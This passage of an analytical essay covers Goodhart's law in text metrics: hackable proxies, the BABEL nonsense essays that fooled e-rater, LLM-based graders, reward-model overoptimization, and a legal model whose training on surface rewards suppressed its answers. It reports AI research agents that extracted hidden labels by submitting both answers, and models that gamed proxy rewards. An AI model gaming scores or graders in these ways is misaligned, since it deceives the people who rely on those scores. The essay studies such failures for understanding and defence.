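Choosing by score is still better than choosing at random. But the more candidates the editor ranks, the more likely it is that the score overrates the winner. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) makes this point about AI systems that search for the best of many results. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which raising the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

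Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection moves into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Among reports with zero to five connectives per 100 tokens, the ones with more might well explain more, but that would not tell us whether passage B, which has 25.9, explains anything. The relationship can fail because the fitted version was too simple or because the metric starts to rise for a different reason, as with MTLD. Human texts with a high MTLD draw on a wide vocabulary, but the extreme MTLD of Llama-3.2-3B's high-temperature nonsense came from randomness.

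In causal Goodhart, someone raises the metric without changing what used to raise it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. If informative answers tend to be longer, a reward learned from human preferences may come to favour length, and optimizing it then produces longer answers that are no more informative. Similarly, a style guide that requires a "therefore" in every paragraph would raise connective density without adding any reasoning. The intervention can also change an intermediate step between the goal and the metric. If a company's template requires sections on customers, staff and the environment, the vocabulary of its reports will depend more on the template than on how much happened that year.

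Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with goals of its own. Suppose a spam site learns that a filter for training data keeps pages above a certain distinct-2 score. It can generate thousands of pages and publish only those that pass, so spam makes up more and more of what the filter keeps. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "cobra effect" for cases where the person in charge rewards the metric. The name comes from a possibly apocryphal bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed them. Similarly, a student whose grade depends on TTR can use a thesaurus to raise it, though thesauruses had little effect on scores when nobody had a reason to use them this way.

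In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set adversarial effects aside because its models were not capable enough to manipulate the proxy on purpose. Models can now do this, and Akhbari describes AI research agents that worked out hidden answers by submitting both possible labels for an example and seeing which scored higher.

### When a proxy is safe to optimize

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when raising a proxy can never make things worse. They compare policies, which are rules for choosing the next action, possibly at random. For a language model, the action is the next word. Let J₁(π) be the average total reward that policy π earns under the true reward function, and J₂(π) the average it earns under the proxy. The two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

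J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, the proxy prefers the worse policy. If no such pair exists, the reward functions are unhackable.

The main theorem applies whenever the available policies include an open set, meaning some policy together with every sufficiently small adjustment to its probabilities. On such a set, two unhackable reward functions must rank all the policies in the same order, unless one gives every policy the same value. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, with at least two actions, that every state is reachable, and that the reward depends only on the current step. A score for a single text of limited length can fit this framework if the state is the text so far and the reward is given at the end.

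A small example shows why the condition is so hard to meet. Suppose a system can print three texts whose true quality is 0, 4 and 10, and a metric scores them 0, 5 and 10. The metric ranks the texts correctly, but the system can also choose between them at random. If it prints the best text 45% of the time and the worst text 55% of the time, its average quality and average score are both 4.5. If it always prints the middle text, its quality is 4 and its score is 5. Always printing the middle text therefore scores higher, although the random choice has higher average quality. To rule out every such disagreement, the metric would have to score the middle text at exactly 4.

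The loss in this example is only half a point. The theorem does not establish how large a loss will be or whether training will ever find it, and Skalse and colleagues note that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Laidlaw and colleagues consider the condition too restrictive to be a useful definition of a good proxy. The theorem may not apply strictly to a language model, because a model has far fewer parameters than there are possible contexts. It therefore cannot adjust every probability independently, and its policies may not contain an open set.

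The mathematical results are more favorable when a text metric is used to compare a finite set of policies, such as ten finished systems. Skalse and colleagues prove that such a set always has an unhackable proxy that differs from the true ranking without being constant. For example, the proxy might tie two systems that differ in quality and rank the rest correctly.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this result also requires that the systems' behaviours not all lie on a single line. If system C prints system A's texts half the time and system B's the other half, its average reward is always midway between theirs, so a proxy can only match the true order, reverse it or tie all three. A comparison of just two systems never meets this condition, because two behaviours always lie on a line. The paper also proves the main theorem by another route.

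The finite result guarantees that a suitable proxy exists, but distinct-2 may not be one. In the original chatbot experiment, distinct-2 ranked one system above another that human judges preferred, so the metric was hackable on that short list. Checking that a metric is unhackable on a list requires knowing the true quality of every system on it, and adding one system that prints passage B could make the metric hackable. Scores that pool many texts, as distinct-n usually does, are not averages of separate rewards for each text, so the theorems do not apply to them, although the definition does.

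The same paper uses a cleaning robot to show what a proxy can safely leave out. Three rooms are equally worth cleaning. Rewarding the robot for two of them is unhackable, but rewarding it only for the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic then earns more reward than cleaning both other rooms, though cleaning those two is worth more. As a rule of thumb, leaving things out is safe if together they matter no more than any single thing the proxy includes. Surface metrics leave out content, which matters more to most readers than anything these metrics count.

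### Measures that take work to raise

Schools have good reasons to set exams, even though marks measure knowledge only indirectly. All measurement may be indirect in this way, but a proxy is harder to game when the easiest way to raise it is to do the work.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, consider a student who can study, cheat on a test or copy homework answers. Suppose an hour of studying adds two units of progress to both the test and the homework, while an hour of cheating adds three to the test alone and an hour of copying adds three to the homework alone. Each shortcut raises its own mark faster than studying does. But matching an hour of study on both marks takes 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, a total of 80 minutes. The teacher can therefore weight the two marks so that the student does best by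 only studying. If each shortcut added five units an hour, matching an hour of study would take only 48 minutes, and no grading scheme that rewards higher marks could make studying worthwhile.

Surface metrics look much more like the second case, since finding a synonym or typing "therefore" takes far less time than finding a fact. No weighting of TTR and connective density would give a writer a reason to consult the maintenance log. In the classroom, using two marks helps because studying raises both, while each shortcut raises only one. But padding such as "It matters because it counts" raises both the verb ratio and connective density.

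A metric can also lead to real improvement if improving makes the score easier to raise. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, call a response to a score gaming if it changes the score but not the underlying quality, and improvement if it changes both. In one of their examples, a feature X raises true quality Y, which raises a visible feature Z, and the score uses only Z. People can change X, Z or both, and the model's cost function includes a term, C₁₂, for changing them together. The average improvement in Y is −C₁₂. If C₁₂ is negative, working on X makes Z easier to raise, so Y improves on average even though Z has no effect on it.

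Word variety may meet this condition in a supervised language exam. Without a thesaurus, a learner who wants to use more words has to learn them, and vocabulary is part of what the exam tests. A language model can easily add synonyms without learning new words, so the same ratio could be a poor proxy when used as a training reward, even if it is a fair one in an exam.

Another indirect measure is whether a mechanic who reads a report can name the part to check, such as a valve. A writer can raise this score only by telling the mechanic about the valve, and swapping the words "pump" and "valve" would lower it.

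## Nonsense essays and automated essay scoring

Automated essay scoring is the best-documented case of text with no content earning high marks for its surface features. Most of the evidence concerns e-rater, a program from Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the Graduate Record Examination (GRE) for applicants to graduate school.

Scoring essays by proxy began in the 1960s with Ellis Page, who called the quality a teacher cares about a "trin" and its countable stand-in a "prox". In his example, a computer could not judge whether a student had chosen the right word, but it could count how many of the student's words were missing from a list of common ones. Les Perelman, a former director of writing programmes at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and e-rater's best-known critic, argues in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020) that the technology had hardly progressed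 since then.

### Early attempts to trick e-rater

For *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) invited specialists in writing, language technology and related fields to write essays that e-rater would score too high or too low. Human experts graded the same essays. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, report that the specialists found it easier to get an undeserved high score than an undeserved low one. Repeating paragraphs was enough to inflate a score, as were varied sentence structures, sophisticated words and discourse cues. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, list some of the phrases that influenced e-rater's scores, including "on the other hand" and "in the final analysis". A writer can use these phrases without presenting a contrasting view or any analysis.

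The 2001 study warned only against using e-rater as the sole scorer in high-stakes tests. ETS later added flags for such essays, as Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014) report in a short summary of the study.

Specialists wrote those essays, so the study left open whether an ordinary student could do the same. Bejar, Flor and colleagues (2014), in *On the Vulnerability of Automated Scoring to Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategies (CIRS)*, tested a strategy a student could manage, memorizing a list of impressive synonyms to use in the exam. A program replaced up to 5% of the words in real GRE essays, chosen at random, with longer and rarer synonyms. Between 80% and 90% of the scores did not change.

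That result is reassuring about light use of a thesaurus, but Perelman points out that 5% of a 200-word essay is only ten words. The name of e-rater's vocabulary feature, NWF_MEDIAN, also suggests that it uses a median. If so, changing 5% of the words would barely affect its value, but changing most of them would affect it a lot.

Cahill and colleagues describe a 2014 study in which Higgins and Heilman tested three open-source programs for scoring short answers by lengthening the answers, copying in words from the question or adding general academic vocabulary. Some of these tricks had large effects, but the effects differed greatly between programs, and nobody could have predicted them from the programs' designs alone.

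### BABEL

Defenders of automated scoring often replied that expert writers could fool the programs but students could not. In *BABEL Generator*, Perelman recalls deciding to test this claim with a computer program, since it would be less intelligent than any student. In 2014 he and three undergraduates, Louis Sobel and Damien Jiang of MIT and Milo Beckman of Harvard, built the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator, or BABEL. They met once a week and finished in four weeks.

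A user types in one to three keywords, and BABEL produces an essay of about 500 words. Cahill and colleagues note that nobody has described the method in detail, but that BABEL builds on the Dada Engine, a program that generates random text from a grammar. The essays are mostly grammatical and full of long, rare words, some loosely related to the keywords. One essay about theatre contains the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration."

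The sentence patterns in BABEL's output are easy to see. Essays about holidays, careers and education all contain the words "has not, and in all likelihood never will be", followed by one or more adjectives. Pooling many essays would expose this repetition, as it does with boilerplate, but an essay scorer normally evaluates one essay at a time.

Perelman's team designed BABEL around the published features of e-rater and tried it on four scoring programs, all of which gave its essays high scores. One of them gave an essay on privacy 5.4 out of 6, according to NEPC's *No, Software Still Can't Grade Student Essays*, a commentary by the English teacher Peter Greene. Pearson, another testing company, refused to let Perelman try its Intelligent Essay Assessor.

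Perelman got access to e-rater by paying for a GRE practice website. Each practice test has two essays, one arguing for a position and one analysing somebody else's argument. E-rater scored 38 BABEL essays on a scale of 1 to 6, and none got less than a 4.

| Length of essay | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 540 words | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 540–949 words | 0 | 11 | 2 |
| 950–998 words | 0 | 7 | 14 |

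Perelman made the longer essays by generating two from the same keywords and randomly interleaving their paragraphs. They scored higher than the short essays, even though this process would ruin most real arguments. The comparison was not a controlled experiment, because the topics and the random text varied along with the length. The only score of zero went to an essay of 1,071 words, which exceeded the word limit.

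The website also returned written feedback. It praised one BABEL essay because it "articulates a clear and insightful position on the issue".

### Over 100,000 nonsense essays

Cahill and colleagues, two of them at ETS, repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. They took 100 prompts from five writing tasks: two from a test for graduate school, one from a test for future teachers and two from a test of English proficiency. For each prompt, they picked keywords and had BABEL write at least 1,000 essays. Their text gives a total of 106,239 essays, but the counts in their table add up to 109,211.

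The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of these essays a 4 or 5 and flagged none of them. A 2016 version with three additional features gave noticeably more 3s on three of the five tasks. Scores changed only slightly on the task for future teachers and not at all on one of the English proficiency tasks.

The task with no change is the most surprising, because it asked test takers to compare arguments from two sources, and one of the new features measured how well an essay used its sources. BABEL worked from only a few keywords, yet Perelman estimates from the published charts that almost all of its essays on this task scored 5.

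### Why a weighted sum rewards BABEL

E-rater turns each essay into a list of numbers, x₁ to xₖ, one for each feature, and adds them up with weights:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Linear regression sets the constant b and the weights w₁ to wₖ so that the total is as close as possible to the scores human raters gave to real essays. The table lists the features. The last column compares BABEL essays with essays that students wrote in good faith, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 when a feature has the same distribution in both groups and 1 when the two distributions do not overlap. The ranges cover the five tasks.

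| Feature | Difference between BABEL and students |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary sophistication | 1.00 |
| Word length | 0.97–0.99 |
| Overall grammaticality (2016) | 0.97–1.00 |
| Collocations and prepositions | 0.93–0.99 |
| Grammar errors | 0.75–0.93 |
| Usage errors | 0.56–0.75 |
| Use of sources (2016, one task only) | 0.75 |
| Organization | 0.39–0.77 |
| Development | 0.26–0.77 |
| Discourse coherence (2016) | 0.22–0.88 |
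| Sentence variety | 0.17–0.43 |
| Mechanics errors, such as spelling | 0.21–0.37 |

Cahill and colleagues had matched the BABEL essays and students' essays on e-rater scores, so the two groups got about the same marks despite enormous differences in vocabulary and word length. Their explanation is that e-rater uses the value of each feature without checking whether it is normal for a real essay. BABEL essays' rare words, transition phrases, varied sentences and lack of spelling mistakes each raise the score.

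Suppose a scorer measures vocabulary, correctness and length in standard deviations above the average essay, and calculates the score as 3.5 + 0.4 × (vocabulary + correctness + length). A sensible essay that is average on all three features scores 3.5. A nonsense essay with values of 3 for vocabulary and 1 for each of the other two features scores 5.5. The essays used to set the weights may not have included any with a vocabulary value near 3, but the formula still applies the same weight at that level, a problem Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal Goodhart.

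Human raters also require an essay to make sense before they give it credit for vocabulary. A weighted sum can't include this requirement, because a low value on one feature takes off some points while the other features still add theirs. This probably explains why three new features lowered BABEL's scores only modestly.

One of those features is called "discourse coherence", but it relies on transition cues and chains of related words, which are signs of cohesion rather than coherence. On the second graduate-school task, its values for BABEL and student essays overlapped heavily, with a difference of only 0.22. Perelman describes e-rater's measures of development and organization as equally shallow, saying they depend on the number and length of an essay's paragraphs or similar units.

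### The detector

Cahill and colleagues then trained a classifier to recognize BABEL essays from e-rater's existing features. They used a random forest, which combines the predictions of multiple decision trees, each based on a series of tests on the feature values. It correctly classified all 41,260 essays held out from training, including 21,851 from BABEL.

Separating BABEL's nonsense from the students' essays was easier than it sounds, because the vocabulary feature had a difference of 1.00 on every task. For any one task, a single cut-off on that feature would have separated nearly all the nonsense from the students' work. The classifier therefore identifies BABEL essays by their highly unusual vocabulary and does not need to detect that the sentences are meaningless. A version of BABEL that used ordinary words might well have gone undetected.

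ETS also needed to know whether the detector would flag honest students, so Cahill and colleagues ran it on 434,656 essays from real tests. Their table shows that it flagged 90, or about one in 4,800. Almost all of these were very poor, though one had a human score of 2. The abstract reports only 76 flagged essays, all of which human raters had marked as unscorable or given a 1, but that figure covers just one of the five tasks.

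The flagged essay they print summarizes a text about flatworms and is full of misspellings. It refers to the "perusing sectiom", which looks like "reading section" with a synonym swapped in, and to "conceivable" methods where a student would normally write "possible". This may be the closest thing in the data to a real test taker using BABEL's strategy.

### Measuring whether the words belong together

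Cahill and colleagues also wanted a check that did not depend on BABEL's particular habits. They used embeddings again, but for single words, with lists of numbers learned from 100 billion words of news. The relatedness of two words is the cosine of the angle between their lists, cos(vᵢ, vⱼ). For an essay with m content words, the semantic cohesion is the average over all pairs:

cohesion = [2 / (m(m − 1))] × Σ cos(vᵢ, vⱼ), summed over all i < j

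The pair "snow" and "holiday" should raise the average more than the pair "holiday" and "gluttony". The table gives the results, with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic in the last column.

| Task | BABEL | Students | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: arguing a position (graduate school) | 0.096 | 0.126 | 0.90 |
| B: evaluating an argument (graduate school) | 0.092 | 0.114 | 0.94 |
| C: supporting a position (future teachers) | 0.095 | 0.135 | 0.98 |
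| D: opinion essay (English proficiency) | 0.093 | 0.132 | 0.98 |
| E: comparing two sources (English proficiency) | 0.093 | 0.103 | 0.60 |

On the first four tasks, even the most cohesive BABEL essays only matched the least cohesive student essays. On the fifth, the two groups overlapped considerably, so a cut-off strict enough to flag most of the BABEL essays would also have flagged many student essays. Cahill and colleagues call the measure promising and say it needs more research.

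This check is more sensitive to meaning than any other part of e-rater, but it detects only one kind of failure. It catches BABEL essays because their words are unrelated to one another. A tautological essay would be harder to catch because restating a claim requires pairs of closely related words. Passage B, the empty argument, is full of such pairs. An essay in that style would probably pass easily, and so would boilerplate that stayed on one subject. This is an inference from the formula, since Cahill and colleagues tried the measure only on BABEL essays.

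Adding an upper limit on cohesion would not solve the problem, because a report like passage A, which repeatedly mentions the pump and its valve, would also have a high average.

### The dispute between Perelman and ETS

Both sides agree that no student could use BABEL in an exam room. Cahill and colleagues conclude that the risk is limited. They say students are unlikely to produce such text even from memory. They also say that in high-stakes tests, ETS sends an essay to expert human raters when e-rater's score is far from the first human score, and usually discards e-rater's score. Where no human rater is available, as on a practice website, the detector could return a zero.

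Perelman concludes the opposite, that the detector "solves a problem that does not exist". His team built BABEL to show that e-rater was measuring the wrong thing, and filtering out BABEL's output does not change what e-rater measures. He compares the features to shelves of books in a house, which usually suggest that the owner reads a lot, although a decorator can buy books by the foot.

Perelman warns that test preparation companies know what e-rater rewards and can teach students to write longer essays and memorize rare words. He expects teachers to do the same if the tests matter enough. In an older example, which Kenneth Bruffee described in 1983, students repeated "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph after paragraph, in a batch of placement essays at Brooklyn College. The human readers noticed at once, but Perelman thinks a program would have rewarded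 the pattern.

Some of Perelman's best evidence comes from ETS. In 2012, its researchers found that e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher on average than human raters did. They suggested that coaching schools might be part of the reason, because students there memorize long passages that are grammatical and well organized but somewhat off topic. He offers another possible reason, that e-rater misses many mistakes with articles and prepositions. The two explanations are hard to separate from average scores.

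Human raters protect against BABEL essays better than against coached ones. Under the GRE rules that Perelman quotes, the final score was the average of one human score and e-rater's if the two closely agreed, and a second human read the essay if they did not. A human would score a BABEL essay so far below e-rater that it would go to a second reader. A padded essay that deserves a 3 and gets a 3.5 from e-rater might not, and the padding would then raise the final score by a quarter of a point.

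Perelman's experiment doesn't show how much a coached student would gain, because he submitted essays made entirely of nonsense. Cahill and colleagues note that essays with only a fraction of it may not fool a scorer as well, and the 2014 synonym study supports them for small amounts. But Perelman is right that the 2016 engine still gave good marks to gibberish, which is hard to reconcile with ETS's statement at the time that GRE scoring mainly emphasized critical thinking and analysis. Australia had planned to introduce automated scoring of its national school writing tests by 2020 but postponed it indefinitely, partly because of Perelman's campaign.

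### Neural scorers

Around the same time, researchers were replacing hand-picked features with neural networks that learned directly from graded essays. *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!* (2020) tested two of these networks, SkipFlow and MANN, on 15 BABEL samples. SkipFlow gave one essay 22 points out of 30, and MANN gave it 18.

The reasons were different from e-rater's. MANN lowered an essay's score for rare words like "legerdemain" and "propinquity" and raised it for common ones like "celebration". Neither network checked the logic, and the phrase "house is both innumerable and consummate" still had a positive effect on the score. *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021) concluded that such scorers treat an essay as a bag of words instead of a connected piece of writing. Learning the features from data had changed which words raised the score, but the score still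 did not depend on the words' combined meaning.

### Templates and AI-written essays

Real test takers are more likely to use boilerplate than to submit BABEL essays. *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy* (Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues, 2013), an ETS study, examines "shell language", stock filler that makes an essay longer. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes test takers with weak English who memorize whole templates to fool the scorer. The researchers trained a detector for these templates and found that it needs regular updating, presumably because the templates change. Deciding what to flag is also difficult, since a test taker may begin with a memorized opening and continue in their own words. *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human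 judgement and AI systems* (Hughes and Clesham, 2024), from Pearson, describes a way to combine human judgement with automated scoring to counter such gaming.

Language models let anyone produce fluent but shallow essays. *AI-generated Essays* (2024) compared e-rater with human raters on GRE essays written by a range of models and found that e-rater tended to give them higher scores than the human raters did. The study describes the essays as having almost perfect language "but with shallow meanings", and the human raters recognized this shallowness. The essays make sense, unlike BABEL essays, so a test for unrelated words would do little to detect them.

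Hao (2026), a director of research at ETS, gives ETS's view of the result in *AI-assisted Writing*. E-rater's weights come from human essays, in which good grammar and organization usually accompany good reasoning. AI-written essays break that link, so applying the same weights to them inflates their scores. Hao says this does not mean e-rater is flawed, only that the assumptions behind it have changed. This fairly explains how e-rater came to behave this way, but BABEL had already broken the same link in 2014. Hao recommends screening out AI-written essays where the rules forbid them and giving more weight to evidence and reasoning. The problem mainly affects unsupervised work, since exam centres can keep AI tools out.

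### Scorers built on language models

Newer essay scorers ask a language model to apply a rubric to the whole text, and they can do well on honest essays. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) had GPT and Gemini models score more than 1,500 Estonian trial exam essays with the official rubric. The models performed comparably to human raters, and their scores tended to fall within the human range. Karjus and colleagues still want people to make the final decision, as European law requires for exams of this kind.

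Human scores are also an imperfect standard. One assessor gave a simple but mostly grammatical Estonian essay 19 points out of 27 and the other gave it zero, though Karjus and colleagues suspect that this may be an error in the data.

Models without special preparation do less well. Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, gave over 5,000 essays to six GPT and Llama models and found only weak agreement with human grades. The models scored short or underdeveloped essays higher than people did, and longer essays with small grammar or spelling mistakes lower. This reverses e-rater's preference for length, but it may not help against empty writing, because these models overrate essays that state a claim and never develop it.

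Walsh and Ivan ran the most direct test of padding. Their scorer grades short answers to questions about personal and professional skills, such as how two friends leading a group project should settle a disagreement. GPT-5 models detect relevant behaviour, such as suggesting a way to resolve the conflict, and a regression combines the results into a score from 1 to 5. The regression resembles e-rater's, but its features depend on what the answer proposes. Walsh and Ivan altered 545 real answers and scored them again.

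| Change to the answer | Average words | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 3.11 |
| Whole answer repeated | 107 | 2.82 |
| Sentence naming the skill being tested | 62 | 3.09 |
| Summary of the scenario | 96 | 3.12 |
| Stock sentence about being respectful | 66 | 3.28 |
| Moved to another question on the same skill | – | 2.38 |
| Moved to a question on a different skill | – | 1.69 |

Repeating the answer, which had fooled e-rater in 2001, now lowered the score. Restating the scenario made the answers 77% longer but did not raise their scores. Random spelling mistakes made little difference until they affected more than 30% of the characters, so the scorer also ignored surface features that a writing test would count.

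The only padding that worked was "I would approach the situation in a respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental manner," which raised the average score by 0.17 points. Walsh and Ivan regard this sentence as having some relevant content, which is true, but it is boilerplate that would fit almost any question about a disagreement. The scores also became less spread out, which suggests that weak answers gained the most. Human raters did not mark the altered answers, so they might have been just as generous.

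These results are a large improvement on e-rater's record with BABEL, but they come from one scorer and one test, and both authors work for the company that sells the test. Walsh and Ivan did not try answers made up entirely of nonsense or tautology. The closest they tried were misplaced answers, and 65% of those moved to a different skill still scored above the minimum.

*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) replaced students' short answers with fixed text such as "solution" or "I don't know", or with claims about the answer's quality. The model rejected over 90% of these. But when given only the word "solution", it sometimes worked out a correct justification from the reference answer and credited the student with it, a mistake e-rater could not make. A vague essay might benefit in the same way if a model fills in the reasoning the writer left out.

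Decorating an essay can still raise its score on some AI models. For the blog post *I ran over 1,000 API calls*, a parent had an AI model rewrite a mediocre school essay with phrases from the rubric, words like "ergo" and "vis-à-vis", and a made-up Stanford study. Three of four OpenAI models gave the result 10 out of 10. The fourth, GPT-5.2, scored it more than 1.5 points higher than before. A stricter rubric cut the honest version's score from 8.40 to 6.15, but the decorated one still got full marks, so the gap between the two scores grew. This was an informal test of a single altered essay, and having each model grade it 20 times cannot show how other essays would fare. The fake study also differs from empty wording, because a grader has to look it up to discover that it doesn't exist.

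## Models trained to raise a surface score

Reinforcement learning shifts a model towards responses that score well, which automates the search a student would otherwise do by hand to fool an essay scorer. In several experiments, researchers made a surface metric part of the score. The results ranged from useless text to real improvement, depending mostly on what else the score included.

### Six edits that fooled a readability formula

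Even without any training, mechanical edits can move a surface score a long way. Tanprasert and Kauchak (2021), in *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric*, studied programs that rewrite difficult sentences in simpler language. Researchers often compared such programs by their Flesch-Kincaid grade level, an estimate of the school grade a reader needs to understand a text:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

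A lower grade means easier text. The formula dates from 1975 and comes from reading tests of 531 Navy personnel on passages from training manuals. It treats a full stop as the end of a real sentence, which was a safe assumption for those passages because people had written them, mostly without errors.

Tanprasert and Kauchak edited the output of five simplification programs in six ways. The table lists the scores of one program, Dress-Ls, after they applied each edit to every sentence. BLEU and SARI compare the output with human-written simplifications, and higher scores are better.

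| Edit to every sentence | Grade level | BLEU | SARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.02 | 0.237 | 0.363 |
| Insert a full stop at random | 1.42 | 0.195 | 0.361 |
| Insert "the" at random | 5.19 | 0.199 | 0.362 |
| Replace the longest word with "the" | 3.62 | 0.205 | 0.362 |
| Replace a random word with a full stop | 1.44 | 0.198 | 0.360 |
| Replace a random word with "the" | 4.70 | 0.199 | 0.361 |
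| Insert a full stop and replace the longest word | 0.16 | 0.171 | 0.360 |

Extra full stops caused most of the drop in grade level, because adding one to each sentence halves the average sentence length. By this formula, "The pump failed at. Noon." is easier to read than "The pump failed at noon." The other two metrics showed little sign of the problem. SARI barely changed, and BLEU fell by at most 28% while the grade level fell by 97%.

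Much lighter editing would have changed a ranking. Adding a stray full stop to one sentence in ten would have improved Dress-Ls's score from 5.02 to 4.54, ahead of the previous leader's 4.78. Dress-Ls would also have stayed first on BLEU and SARI. Tanprasert and Kauchak point out that a program can gain this advantage unintentionally if its design favours splitting sentences.

### True quality peaks while the proxy rises

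*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured how quality changes as optimization gets stronger. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI wanted to compare a proxy with true quality at every stage, but human ratings on that scale would have cost too much. In place of human raters, they used a large reward model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller models trained to predict those labels served as the proxies.

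Gao and his coauthors optimized against these proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model itself to raise the proxy score. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

Two short formulas fit the gold score. In both, d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimized behaviour has moved from the model's original behaviour:

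- best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes the early benefit of optimizing, and β describes how fast the proxy becomes misleading. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n, and the gain is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

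Larger proxy models and more labelled pairs reduced the damage. A penalty for moving away from the original model, which is a common safeguard, did not reduce it. The penalty worked like stopping the training early, and at any given distance from the original model the gold score was no better than without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

The gold model only approximates human preferences, so the experiment can't show where quality would have peaked for real readers. The proxies were also trained on the gold model's labels. A count of words or connectives isn't based on any judgment of quality, so quality might peak much sooner when a model is trained to raise that count.

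### How training turns a score into a target

Most of the experiments with surface scores use a method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. One round of training goes like this:

1. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, often four or eight.
2. A program computes a reward for each response.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each one and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's "advantage".
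4. Training makes the tokens of responses with a positive advantage more probable and those of responses with a negative advantage less probable.

Suppose the reward is the number of connectives, and four responses contain 2, 4, 4 and 6. The average is 4 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. The update makes everything in the last response more likely, including its connectives. The next group will probably contain slightly more of them, and its responses are compared with the new average, so the procedure sets no limit on how many connectives a text should have.

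Dividing by the standard deviation also makes small differences count as much as large ones. Rewards of 0.02, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.06 give the same advantages as 2, 4, 4 and 6. This matters when a surface score is a small bonus added to a reward for correct answers. If every response to a hard question is wrong, they all get the same correctness reward, and the bonus alone determines which way the model changes.

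### A legal model that stopped answering

In *Better Call Reward*, Subramanyam Sahoo and Justin Shenk trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, using a reward that consisted only of surface features. The training covered 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal question, such as whether a piece of evidence was hearsay or whether a court had jurisdiction. They instructed the model to finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No".

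The reward for a response was

r = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal terms + 0.3 × length

Each feature is measured in standard deviations above the original model's average, with a minimum of −3 and a maximum of 3. The original model's responses averaged 108 words, and every extra 67 words or so added 0.3 to the reward, up to about 308 words. The formula doesn't measure whether a response answers the question or whether the answer is correct.

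After 476 training steps, which took about four hours on one chip, Sahoo and Shenk tested the model on 320 new questions. They counted a response without an answer line as wrong.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.500 | 0.072 |
| Share of responses with an answer line | 0.900 | 0.109 |
| Accuracy when it answered | 0.556 | 0.657 |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
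| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

Accuracy fell on all 16 kinds of question, and on nine of them it fell to zero. The missing answer lines account for the whole drop, since the trained model answered only 10.9% of the questions and got 65.7% of those right, which gives an overall accuracy of 7.2%. That is about 23 right out of 35 answers, too few to tell whether the model had kept its ability. On a smaller test set of 84 questions, it answered five and got one right. The model also had little ability before training. Guessing would give 50% on yes-or-no questions, and it was right on only 55.6% of those it answered. The experiment is therefore much better evidence of whether the model answers than of how well it reasons.

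The most likely reason for the missing answers is a length limit. Responses could not exceed 256 tokens, or roughly 190 words of this kind of text, in either training or testing, but the reward kept increasing with length far beyond that. Responses averaged 136 tokens early in training and 250 in the second half. The instructions put the answer at the end, so a response that ran into the limit was cut off before giving it. Sahoo and Shenk say they cannot yet separate this explanation from a learned preference for not committing to an answer. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would distinguish the two, but they left that to future work.

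On either explanation, the model lost something the reward didn't measure. But the size of the collapse may be largely due to the 256-token limit. With a higher limit, the model might have written a long, ornate response and then answered. The study also used one model, one set of weights and one random seed, so nobody knows how much the numbers would vary between runs.

Length changed far more than the other features, although citations had over three times its weight in the reward. Length rose by 1.84 standard deviations, legal terms by 0.73 and citations by 0.56. GRPO may explain this, because it can only strengthen a feature that differs between responses in the same group. The original model produced about one citation in every 18 responses, so many groups of eight probably contained none, whereas length always varies within a group.

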